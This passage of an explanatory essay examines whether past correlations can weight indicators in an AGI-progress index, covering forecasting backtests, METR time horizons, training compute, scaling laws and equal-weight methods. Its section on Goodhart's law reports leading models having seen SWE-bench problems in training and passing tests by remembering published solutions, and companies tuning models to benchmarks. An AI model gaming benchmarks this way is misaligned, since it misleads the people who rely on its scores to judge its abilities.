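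Crisis models have had some success since then. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports on four models that International Monetary Fund staff had tracked since 1999. One model with a long forecasting horizon did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on a second was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly. So models built on past crises can do well even compared with professional judgement, but someone choosing among the four in 1999 could easily have picked a bad one.

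### The crisis of 2008 and the recessions around it

The 2008 financial crisis was a harder case. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried more than sixty possible causes, including house prices, bank regulation and foreign reserves, and could not link most of them to which countries suffered. Their task was easier than forecasting, because they already knew that a crisis had happened and only had to explain where it was worst.

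Other economists then reported successes with particular indicators. A year later, Rose and Spiegel (2010) checked them in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, using seven measures of how severe the crisis was and six samples of up to 107 countries. Some of the indicators held up when tested one at a time. For example, countries with current account surpluses tended to do better, and those with fast growth in bank credit tended to do worse. Most of these effects became weak or unstable once several indicators went into the same equation.

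The exception was a measure of credit market regulation, which had a significant effect on six of the seven measures of severity. An index maker working from 2008 alone would have given it a lot of weight. But when Rose and Spiegel applied the same equation to the global slowdowns of 1991–92 and 2001–02, the effect often had the opposite sign, and in several samples that opposite effect was significant. It was never significant in the direction found for 2008 in either slowdown.

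Three downturns are too few to tell whether the measure is useless or 2008 was a different kind of crisis. Either way, a set of weights could fail on the next event, because that event may also be of a different kind.

Recession indices have both missed recessions and given false alarms. In the late 1980s, James Stock and Mark Watson designed a leading index that gave the probability of a US recession, and it showed little risk ahead of the one that began in the summer of 1990. The index relied heavily on interest-rate spreads, which had given good warning of earlier recessions but gave much less before this one. The Conference Board's leading index signalled a recession from 2022 until early 2024, but none came.

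### Where past trends have held up

The best evidence for using history comes from technology costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected prices and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six cost-forecasting formulas by fitting each one to the data before a given year and comparing its forecasts with the later data.

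Two simple formulas did well. Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units produced so far, gave the best forecasts. The generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, was close behind.

Another formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, included both time and cumulative production. It fitted past costs well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. They regard this as a sign of overfitting. The likely reason is that production tends to grow exponentially, so it rises almost in step with time, and a regression can't separate their effects on cost.

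AI indicators also rise together, so a regression that assigns them weights may fit past data very well but forecast badly. Even data on 62 technologies were barely enough to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the errors of such forecasts should be. Their method takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the last m years and assumes it will continue. If each year's change is that average plus independent random noise, the expected squared error τ years ahead, measured in units of the estimated yearly noise, is

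(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket comes from future shocks that add up over time, and the second comes from estimating the trend from only m years. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for ten years ahead, so the typical error (the square root) is five times as large at ten years. With 16 yearly changes, the ten-year figure falls to about 19.

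Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice what the formula gives, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they adjusted for this with a single number for all technologies, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, as expected if the trends were stable. This is a success for historical data, since the method uses no knowledge of how the technologies work.

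There are two reasons to discount it a little. The 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent tests, although Farmer and Lafond allow for this by comparing the results with simulated data. They also kept only the 53 of their 66 technologies that had improved significantly over the whole record, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones those would be. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, whose price showed no clear trend, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

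A bigger difference is what they were predicting. Analysts can measure the cost of a solar panel every year, and next year's cost starts from this year's. A breakthrough either happens or doesn't, and the last one is little help in predicting the size of the next. These results support extending an indicator's own trend, as in the chess forecast of 1995, more than they support using one series to predict another.

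### Backtests on AI benchmarks

The closest test in AI also predicted a continuous measure. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the benchmark scores of the best language models. They divided 38 models into four groups by order of release, then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups.

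Each of the six methods starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then use it to predict the score. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other, PC-1, is a single number that summarises a model's results on several benchmarks. The table gives the typical error on the best models, in percentage points.

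| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods both start from the release date. Training compute would probably get a high weight in any index based on past correlation, but it was clearly worse than the date in both two-step comparisons and only slightly better when each was used alone. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date does well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute.

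A good fit does not guarantee accurate predictions. Among the best models, a straight line based on either training compute or release date explained more than 91% of the variation in both general measures. An index maker who looked only at those fits would have had little reason to prefer one over another. Yet the worst method, which predicted Elo from compute and then the benchmark score from Elo, had an error of 19.7 points, more than twice that of the best method.

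The table is weak evidence for ranking the methods. It includes few models that were among the best when they were released. Some test periods also lasted only two months, so a method could do well because little changed.

Pimpale and colleagues also made forecasts that later results could test. They predicted that in January 2026 the best agents, with heavily optimised tools and prompts, would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with a simple setup would solve 54%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest scores published by the turn of the year, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high. That is respectable for a forecast made almost a year ahead. The best agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62.2% at the time, so a forecast of no further progress would have been about 19 points too low.

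Flawed tests in the benchmark may explain some of the six-point gap. OpenAI's February 2026 audit examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those 138, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is enough to make very high scores hard to reach legitimately.

The forecast also had wide uncertainty intervals. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a test of research engineering in machine learning, their interval for matching the human expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Intervals this wide represent the uncertainty fairly, but a single result will rarely contradict them.

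### What sixteen questions can settle

CSET's Foretell project compared projections from past data with forecasts from a crowd. The questions covered technology policy in general, including visas, government spending and scientific publications, rather than AI capabilities alone. For each question, CSET extended the historical trend with a standard statistical method and measured all errors relative to the width of that projection's 95% confidence interval.

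CSET's example is US–China trade in 2020, which was $560 billion. The projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide, and the crowd forecast $510 billion. Divided by the interval's width, the projection's error was 0.5 (75/151) and the crowd's was 0.3 (50/151).

CSET reports a mean error of 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the projections on the first 16 questions to resolve. The crowd did better on eight questions and worse on three, and the other five were too close to call. If people can beat a projection by this much, an index maker should hesitate to set weights from historical data alone.

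But the result depends on very few questions. Leaving out the ties, the crowd won 8 of 11. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 23% of the time. In another version of the results published by CSET, the errors are 0.28 and 0.54, and the crowd wins nine questions and loses two. A split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 6.5% of the time, still above the usual 5% threshold.

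CSET doesn't explain why the versions differ, but the question about the US Defense Department's AI contracts probably accounts for much of the difference. The version with the larger errors lists it among the crowd's biggest misses, because spending came in below the projection. In the other version, spending came in above the projection, as the crowd expected. The comparison is based on 16 questions, so correcting one figure can visibly change it.

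In the version that lists every result, about a third of the crowd's total advantage also came from a single question, which asked what share of software engineering jobs would allow remote work. The answer was far above the trend. Presumably the pandemic made this easy for people to foresee, while a projection from earlier data could not have taken the pandemic into account. The crowd may be just as good at anticipating other breaks in a trend, but this one was unusually obvious.

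CSET itself advises caution because the sample is small and the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions also stayed open after the period being forecast had begun, so forecasters might have used early data. CSET checked the questions most at risk and found this made no material difference.

### How long it takes to find out

An index maker can work out in advance how many events a fair comparison would need. Suppose historical weights really do better than equal weights on 70% of events. The maker wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a test that would give a false positive only 5% of the time. The approximate number of events is

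n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 47

The 0.5 is the share of wins expected from luck alone, 1.96 sets the false-positive rate, and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. An exact calculation using whole numbers of events gives 49 instead of 47. At one breakthrough every 2.4 years, even 47 would take more than a century.

| True share of events on which historical weights do better | Events needed | Years at the past rate of breakthroughs |
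|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 466 |
| 70% | 47 | 113 |
| 80% | 20 | 48 |
| 90% | 10 | 24 |

Confirming even a 90% success rate would take about 24 years. Five events are too few for this test, because one set of weights or the other would win all five by luck 6.25% of the time. With six events, a set of weights must win all six to pass, and weights that truly win 70% of the time have about a 12% chance of doing so.

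US presidential elections pose the same problem, with only one national result every four years, although forecasters at least agree on who won. The political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood calculated in 2024 that it would take at least decades, and possibly far longer, to establish whether one probabilistic forecast of these elections is better than another.

Index makers can use the evidence they have before it meets the 5% threshold. If a maker initially considers it equally likely that historical weights win 70% of the time or only 50%, four wins in five raise the probability of the 70% figure from 50% to about 70%. That justifies preferring historical weights when doing so has few drawbacks, but not putting much trust in the resulting index. The maker can also compare the size of the errors instead of counting wins. This usually requires fewer events, but one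 large error can decide the result, as CSET's remote-work question shows.

Forecasting smaller events would shorten the wait more. An index maker who published four forecasts a year, on measures such as benchmark scores or METR's time horizon, would have 47 results in about 12 years. With 20 forecasts a year, it would take less than two and a half. The true wait would be longer, because one new model can raise several benchmark scores at once, so those results would not be independent. The test would also measure how well the weights predict benchmark scores, and weights that do this well may still predict breakthroughs poorly.

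## When an indicator stops meaning what it used to mean

An index maker may wait years for enough events to test the weights, and in that time the relation between an indicator and progress may change. Researchers may find a new way of making progress that the indicator doesn't measure. Companies may start working to raise the indicator itself, or people may read the forecast and change what they do. In all three cases, weights that were right for the past become wrong, but the index still produces numbers as before.

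### Training compute after GPT-4.5

Until 2024, training compute seemed one of the safest indicators to weight heavily. Each major GPT model had used much more of it than the last, and each was clearly better. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. This is an outside estimate, and Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. Still, an index based on the compute used to train OpenAI's newest model would have fallen during a year of rapid progress.

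Most training compute used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. OpenAI shifted effort to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in subjects like mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. At the time, an extra unit of compute seems to have improved models more when used for reinforcement learning than for a bigger pretraining run. Companies also began letting models do far more computation on each answer. Measures of training compute leave this out because it happens when someone uses the model.

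The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates the size of the change. Before reinforcement learning took off, training compute and METR's time horizon both grew about three- to fourfold a year. The post calculates that two years of faster growth, with the time horizon doubling every three and a half months, would make models' horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. That gain equals roughly two years of ordinary progress, and companies achieved it without increasing their compute spending any faster than before. The post concludes that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed.

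In an invented case, training compute changes by −0.3 over a year and benchmark scores by +1.0, both in standard units, meaning standard deviations of their past yearly changes. The historical record gave compute a weight of 60% and benchmarks 40%:

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 1.0 = +0.22

With weights of 20% and 80%, the same year looks very different:

0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 1.0 = +0.74

The index shows less than a third as much progress with the old weights as with the new ones, and it would fall if compute had a weight above 77%. Nothing in the old record would have led the maker to choose 20/80 weights, because the method that made compute less informative had not been used at scale before.

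The obvious fix is to also count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering questions. This may be a better indicator, but it is a new one with only a couple of years of history, and companies disclose even less about these uses of compute than about pretraining.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

A new method can also make an indicator uninformative even if the indicator keeps rising. Until IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the ratings of the best chess programs measured how far they were from a milestone that many people took seriously. After that, the ratings kept climbing but measured how far programs were ahead of people at chess, which has little to do with how close anyone is to AGI.

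The way chess engines are measured also had to change. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the best engines no longer lose to people and would nearly always draw with each other from the normal starting position. Tournament organisers therefore start the games from unbalanced positions to find out which engine is stronger. A gain of 100 rating points today comes from a different contest than a gain of 100 points in 1990.

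The rating also doesn't show why a program improved. Faster hardware and better search rules made programs stronger only at chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) was a much more general advance, since it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one method, starting from only the rules, but in chess ratings it appears only as more points. An index maker who had weighted chess ratings based on their record up to 1997 could not have told from them when this more general advance happened.

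### When companies aim at the indicator

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the observation, now called Goodhart's law, applies to any measure that people are rewarded for improving. AI benchmarks are one such measure, because companies advertise their scores.

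A simple model shows how a correlation can weaken. Let a benchmark score be the sum of a model's real ability, a, and its preparation for that particular test, g. If the two are unrelated, the correlation between score and ability is

r = SD(a) / √(SD(a)² + SD(g)²)

When preparation varies half as much as ability, r is 0.89. If companies then start competing for the top score and preparation varies twice as much as ability, r falls to 0.45. An index maker who set the weight before the competition began would still be using 0.89.

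OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability after an audit found two faults. Some tests reject correct solutions, as described in the previous section, and leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Flawed tests lower scores and memorization raises them, so the two faults can partly cancel out and leave a believable score.

What a gain indicates then depends on the starting score. A model that failed all 82 of the problems known to be flawed and solved the other 418 would score about 84%. A rise from 50% to 60% probably did reflect better programming, but a rise from 84% to 90% might come from models that remember the published solution and so pass a test that would reject an original one. The audit doesn't show how common this was. OpenAI chose the 138 problems it examined because models often failed them, so the other 362 probably have a lower share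 of flawed tests.

Goodhart's law can apply even when no one cheats. Training models on thousands of programming exercises is useful and may make them much better at programming. But if a company chooses the exercises because they resemble a benchmark, its models' scores on that benchmark will rise faster than the ability those scores used to indicate.

### When people respond to the forecast

Goodhart's law concerns people who try to move the indicator. Economists have also studied people who change their behaviour because of a policy or a forecast. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because they depend partly on people's expectations, which can change with the policy.

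The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower in years of higher inflation, and some policymakers concluded that they could create jobs by allowing a little more inflation. Once workers and companies expected the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and it no longer created jobs. By 1975, the United States had inflation of about 9% and unemployment of 8.5%. The earlier correlation was real, but it depended on people not expecting policymakers to exploit it.

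A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps setting out what chipmakers and their suppliers would each have to deliver, and when, for the trend to continue. Moore's law forecast chip density very well for decades, partly because companies used it to coordinate their plans.

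Training compute may no longer indicate what it used to. Companies buy computing capacity, and investors fund it, because they have seen graphs linking compute to better models and expect the trend to continue. An index that gave compute a high weight and indicated that AGI was near could attract more investment. That money would buy more compute and raise the index again, even if AI had come no closer to AGI.

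A rising index can also lead companies to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If companies did so because an index was rising fast, the breakthroughs it had correctly predicted would come late or not at all, and its maker would record a false alarm. Sarma and colleagues count this kind of feedback among the limitations of current AGI forecasting. For now, it is a serious problem only for famous indexes.

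### How the pace has changed since 2024

The two most quoted measures of general progress both sped up in 2024. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), who introduced METR's time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. It notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

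In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted those three best. The reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves also fitted each measure well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

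METR's figures also depend on which tasks it uses. In January 2026, it enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated (METR, 2026). Its estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. As a result, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It also regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the leading models reached that level in the spring of 2026.

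*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* offers a more sceptical explanation for the 2024 change. Benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with ability, so the same improvement in ability raises scores more on a steeper benchmark. By the essay's calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onward are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and they concentrate on the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models do well. METR's tasks combine very short software actions with longer jobs, and the trend bends upward at about the point where models finish the short actions and move on to the longer jobs. WeirdML, where Epoch AI found no acceleration, is a single benchmark and less steep than the newer ones. The agreement between Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon may therefore come from a shared flaw in measurement, in which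 case they don't confirm each other.

Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this argument. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated Epoch AI's index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no change in trend that year, but a similar doubling of speed in late 2025. If steeper benchmarks alone were responsible, every company's trend should have steepened at the same time. But OpenAI had reasoning models first, so the pattern is still compatible with new benchmarks that happened to favour reasoning models.

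If AI progress really did speed up while training compute kept growing at about its old rate, the same growth in compute has come with more progress since 2024 than before. If the benchmarks changed instead, a ten-point gain in 2026 represents less progress than a ten-point gain in 2022. Either way, weights based on a record that spans both periods will average two different relationships between the indicators and progress.

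### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now help build their successors, which could change the meaning of several indicators at once. The number of researchers at a company used to be a reasonable measure of its research effort. If each researcher gets twice as much done with AI, the headcount understates that effort by half.

Other indicators will overstate progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher produces, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. On his estimate, an index that used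 code output to measure research output, as it could have in 2023, might show an eightfold gain when the true gain could be nearer to twofold.

The most thorough evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main conclusions at length. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An index that relied on compute would therefore have missed the change.

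The benchmark evidence behind the doubling is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a dashboard that summarises METR's report, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this scale before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR added other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been behind the leaders in 2025 and catching up since, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. Anyone using the older scores to measure acceleration therefore has to judge first how far Goodhart's law affected them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an account from a small news site,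 gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's other reasons for doubt. The index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is very uncertain.

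Staff surveys don't help much. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR has good reason to treat these answers as very weak evidence, because developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Even if the estimate were right for individuals, the company as a whole sped up by a factor of only about two.

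Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. People with only the public evidence have proposed other explanations. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well.

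For someone setting weights, the cause of the acceleration matters more than the exact speed. If it was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, the indicators would have new but stable relations to progress, which could be estimated again after a few years. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, the relations will keep changing, and any fixed weights will be out of date by the time there is enough data to estimate them. Globaia reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, progress in 2027 would equal about two years at the earlier rate if the gain is one-time, and four to five years if AI keeps speeding up its own development. METR's public evidence fits both cases, but it supports fairly well the conclusion that something changed at Anthropic after October 2025 and that training compute doesn't explain it.

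Measurement may not improve in time to settle the question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports, based on METR's tests of public models, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### What has stayed constant

Defenders of historical weights can fairly answer that some relations in AI have been remarkably stable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the training loss of language models, which is the size of their errors when they predict text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute increased:

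Loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute, used as efficiently as possible. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, and some of the trends in the study held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Few relations in the social sciences come anywhere near that. Sarma and colleagues, who are critical of most AGI forecasting, still list scaling laws and compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value.

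Every forecasting method has to assume that something stays the same. Even an expert who ignores historical correlations relies on beliefs about how AI works, and those beliefs also come from past experience. The fact that relations can change is therefore a reason to ask which ones are likely to last, not a reason to ignore history. A curve that has held across a ten-million-fold range of compute is more likely to last than a correlation based on six breakthroughs.

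Parts of the scaling laws changed quickly. Kaplan and colleagues advised that a company with ten times more compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times more text. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that it should increase both by about 3.2 times. The curve kept its general shape, but anyone who had used model size as an indicator would have had to rethink it, because the best models no longer had to be the largest.

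The rate at which loss falls has also changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured how well each model predicted a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This doesn't contradict Kaplan and colleagues, whose curve relates loss to compute rather than to time. OpenAI may have used more compute, or used it more efficiently. But anyone who extended the steady 2022–2025 trend would have been badly wrong within months. The test also covers only one company's code, so training on a larger share of code could make loss fall faster on this test than on other text.

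Loss is also several steps away from what an index of progress toward AGI is supposed to measure. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) collected existing results on whether performance on practical tasks can be predicted from smaller models as smoothly as loss can. Performance followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. In the others, it could stay flat, jump suddenly or get worse as models improved at predicting text. The paper also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the pattern completely. The 39% applies to particular tasks and methods and doesn't directly measure breakthroughs, but the maker of an index can hardly expect the later steps, from task scores to breakthroughs and from breakthroughs to AGI, to be more regular.

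The relation between compute and loss has the best record, and confidence should fall with each step beyond it. Looser relations can also hold for a while when methods don't change much. Epoch AI's index rose along a nearly straight line before the 2024 break and along another one after it. Weights fitted to one of those periods may work well until the next break, so whoever sets the weights needs a way to notice when it happens.

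### Checking for a change

The simplest check is a rolling correlation. The maker calculates the correlation over a moving window, such as the last five years, and compares it with earlier windows. In a made-up example, an indicator's correlation with breakthroughs is 0.8 in one five-year window and −0.5 in the next. If the averages and spreads are the same in both windows, the correlation over all ten years is 0.15, which describes neither half. Rolling windows would show the change, but they are very noisy. After Fisher's transformation, described earlier, the two correlations differ by 1.65 with a standard error of 1, so even a fall from 0.8 to −0.5 is not significant at the 5% level.

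The maker should also track slopes, because correlation doesn't measure how steep the line is. If each extra unit of compute came with one point of progress before 2024 and two points after, the correlation could be almost perfect in both periods even though the slope had doubled.

A formal test for a break compares one line through the whole record with separate lines for the periods before and after a chosen date. The version that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960 uses

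F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

where S is the sum of squared errors from the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two separate lines, n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in each line. With 12 yearly observations and two coefficients, let the separate lines cut the squared errors from 20 to 10. Then F = (10/2) / (10/8) = 4.0, below the 4.46 needed for significance at the 5% level. So halving the errors isn't enough. A maker who tries every possible date and reports the best one needs an even higher threshold, for the same reason as someone who tries 40 indicators.

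With so little data, a maker who waits for statistical significance will usually react years too late. It makes more sense to treat a large fall in a rolling correlation as a reason to investigate, and to look for causes directly. The shift to reinforcement learning was public knowledge from September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, long before any test on yearly data could have detected it. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends. To check a benchmark, the maker can write a private set of similar questions and give both sets to each new model. If the public score rises by 20 points and the private one by 5, most of the public gain probably comes from preparation for that benchmark.

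The rule for retiring indicators should be set in advance, because people who decide case by case can keep the indicators that give the result they want. The rule might drop a benchmark when the best systems score within five points of the highest score possible without cheating, when an audit finds more than a tenth of its questions faulty, or when the gap between public and private scores passes a set limit. For an input such as training compute, it might require a review whenever companies start spending heavily on something the indicator's definition leaves out.

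Retiring an indicator will usually make the index change abruptly. In the example with indicators A, B and C, the index was 67, and A had reached 90 out of 100. If the maker drops A and divides its weight between B and C in proportion to their existing weights, the index falls to 41, although no AI system has become worse. Statisticians who maintain price indices handle this by linking, which means calculating the old and new versions for the same date and adjusting the new one to start where the old one stopped. Here that means adding about 26 points. But the linked index can run past 100, so if 100 was supposed to stand for AGI, it no longer does.

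Linking also requires a period covered by both versions. When METR changed its tasks, it recalculated the time horizons of older models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides both versions with the raw data, so anyone can see how much of a change in the trend came from the tasks. By contrast, a new version of an index from the company Artificial Analysis covered only the newest models, so Globaia could no longer use it to show progress since 2023 and had to switch to Epoch AI's.

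## Equal weights and weights from how benchmarks move together

Weights based on past breakthroughs need a long record, and the relations behind them may change before that record has built up. An index maker can avoid needing the record by giving every indicator the same weight or by estimating a general ability from how scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. Equal weights have often performed better than fitted weights.

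### Equal weights against regression

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared three ways of predicting how people would turn out: human judgement, regression, and a plain sum of the same predictors. For the sum, Dawes put the predictors on a common scale and set their signs so that higher values should mean a better outcome. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes. The regression results are for cases that weren't used to set its weights.

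| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 students | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat regression for both groups of students. Regression won clearly only for the patients, where it had 78 cases per predictor. For the grades it had nine. For the faculty ratings it had about 18, because the weights came from half the sample, and it still lost by a wide margin. Three comparisons are not many, and Dawes was arguing for simple methods, but the pattern fits the idea that regression needs a lot of data.

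Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, keeping only the direction of each predictor. Predictions made with these weights had an average correlation of 0.51 with the students' grades, not far below regression's 0.57. Most of the predictive value evidently came from choosing sensible predictors and knowing whether each should count for or against a student. Dawes thinks people are good at this but bad at combining the predictors in their heads. An AI index with equal weights still depends on choosing good indicators, because it gives a useless one as much weight as a good one.

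One of Dawes's examples resembles the problem of weighting AGI indicators. A graduate school would like to admit students who will flourish in their profession, but nobody can define this precisely or measure it until some 20 years after they graduate. Without a measured outcome, the school can't use regression to set the weights. Dawes suggests adding up test scores, earlier grades and letters of recommendation anyway, because there are good reasons to think each is positively related to success. An equally weighted AGI index similarly assumes that each indicator is positively related to progress toward AGI.

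Equal weights can also help people settle a disagreement. In the 1970s, officials and campaigners in Denver disagreed over which bullets the police should use. They could not agree on how much weight to give stopping power, serious injury and the danger to bystanders, so two researchers weighted all three equally and had ballistics experts rate the bullets. Everyone involved accepted the resulting choice. As Dawes points out, though, only eight bullets were in serious contention. For every other bullet, some rival was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on at least one, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

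### Why fitted weights lose

Economists have found the same thing when they combine forecasts. A simple average often does better than a combination that gives more weight to forecasters with smaller past errors, even though the weighted combination should be best in theory. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to error in estimating the weights.

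A small example shows how this happens. Two forecasters make independent errors, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the combined forecast then has an error variance of 0.600. A simple average has 0.625, so perfect knowledge of the weights is worth only 4%. But the forecasters' true variances are unknown. If someone estimates the weight from past errors with a standard error of d, the expected variance becomes

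0.600 + 2.5d²

Once d exceeds 0.1, the simple average is better. With eight past errors from each forecaster, d is about 0.17 and the expected variance is 0.67. Matching the simple average takes about 23 past errors from each.

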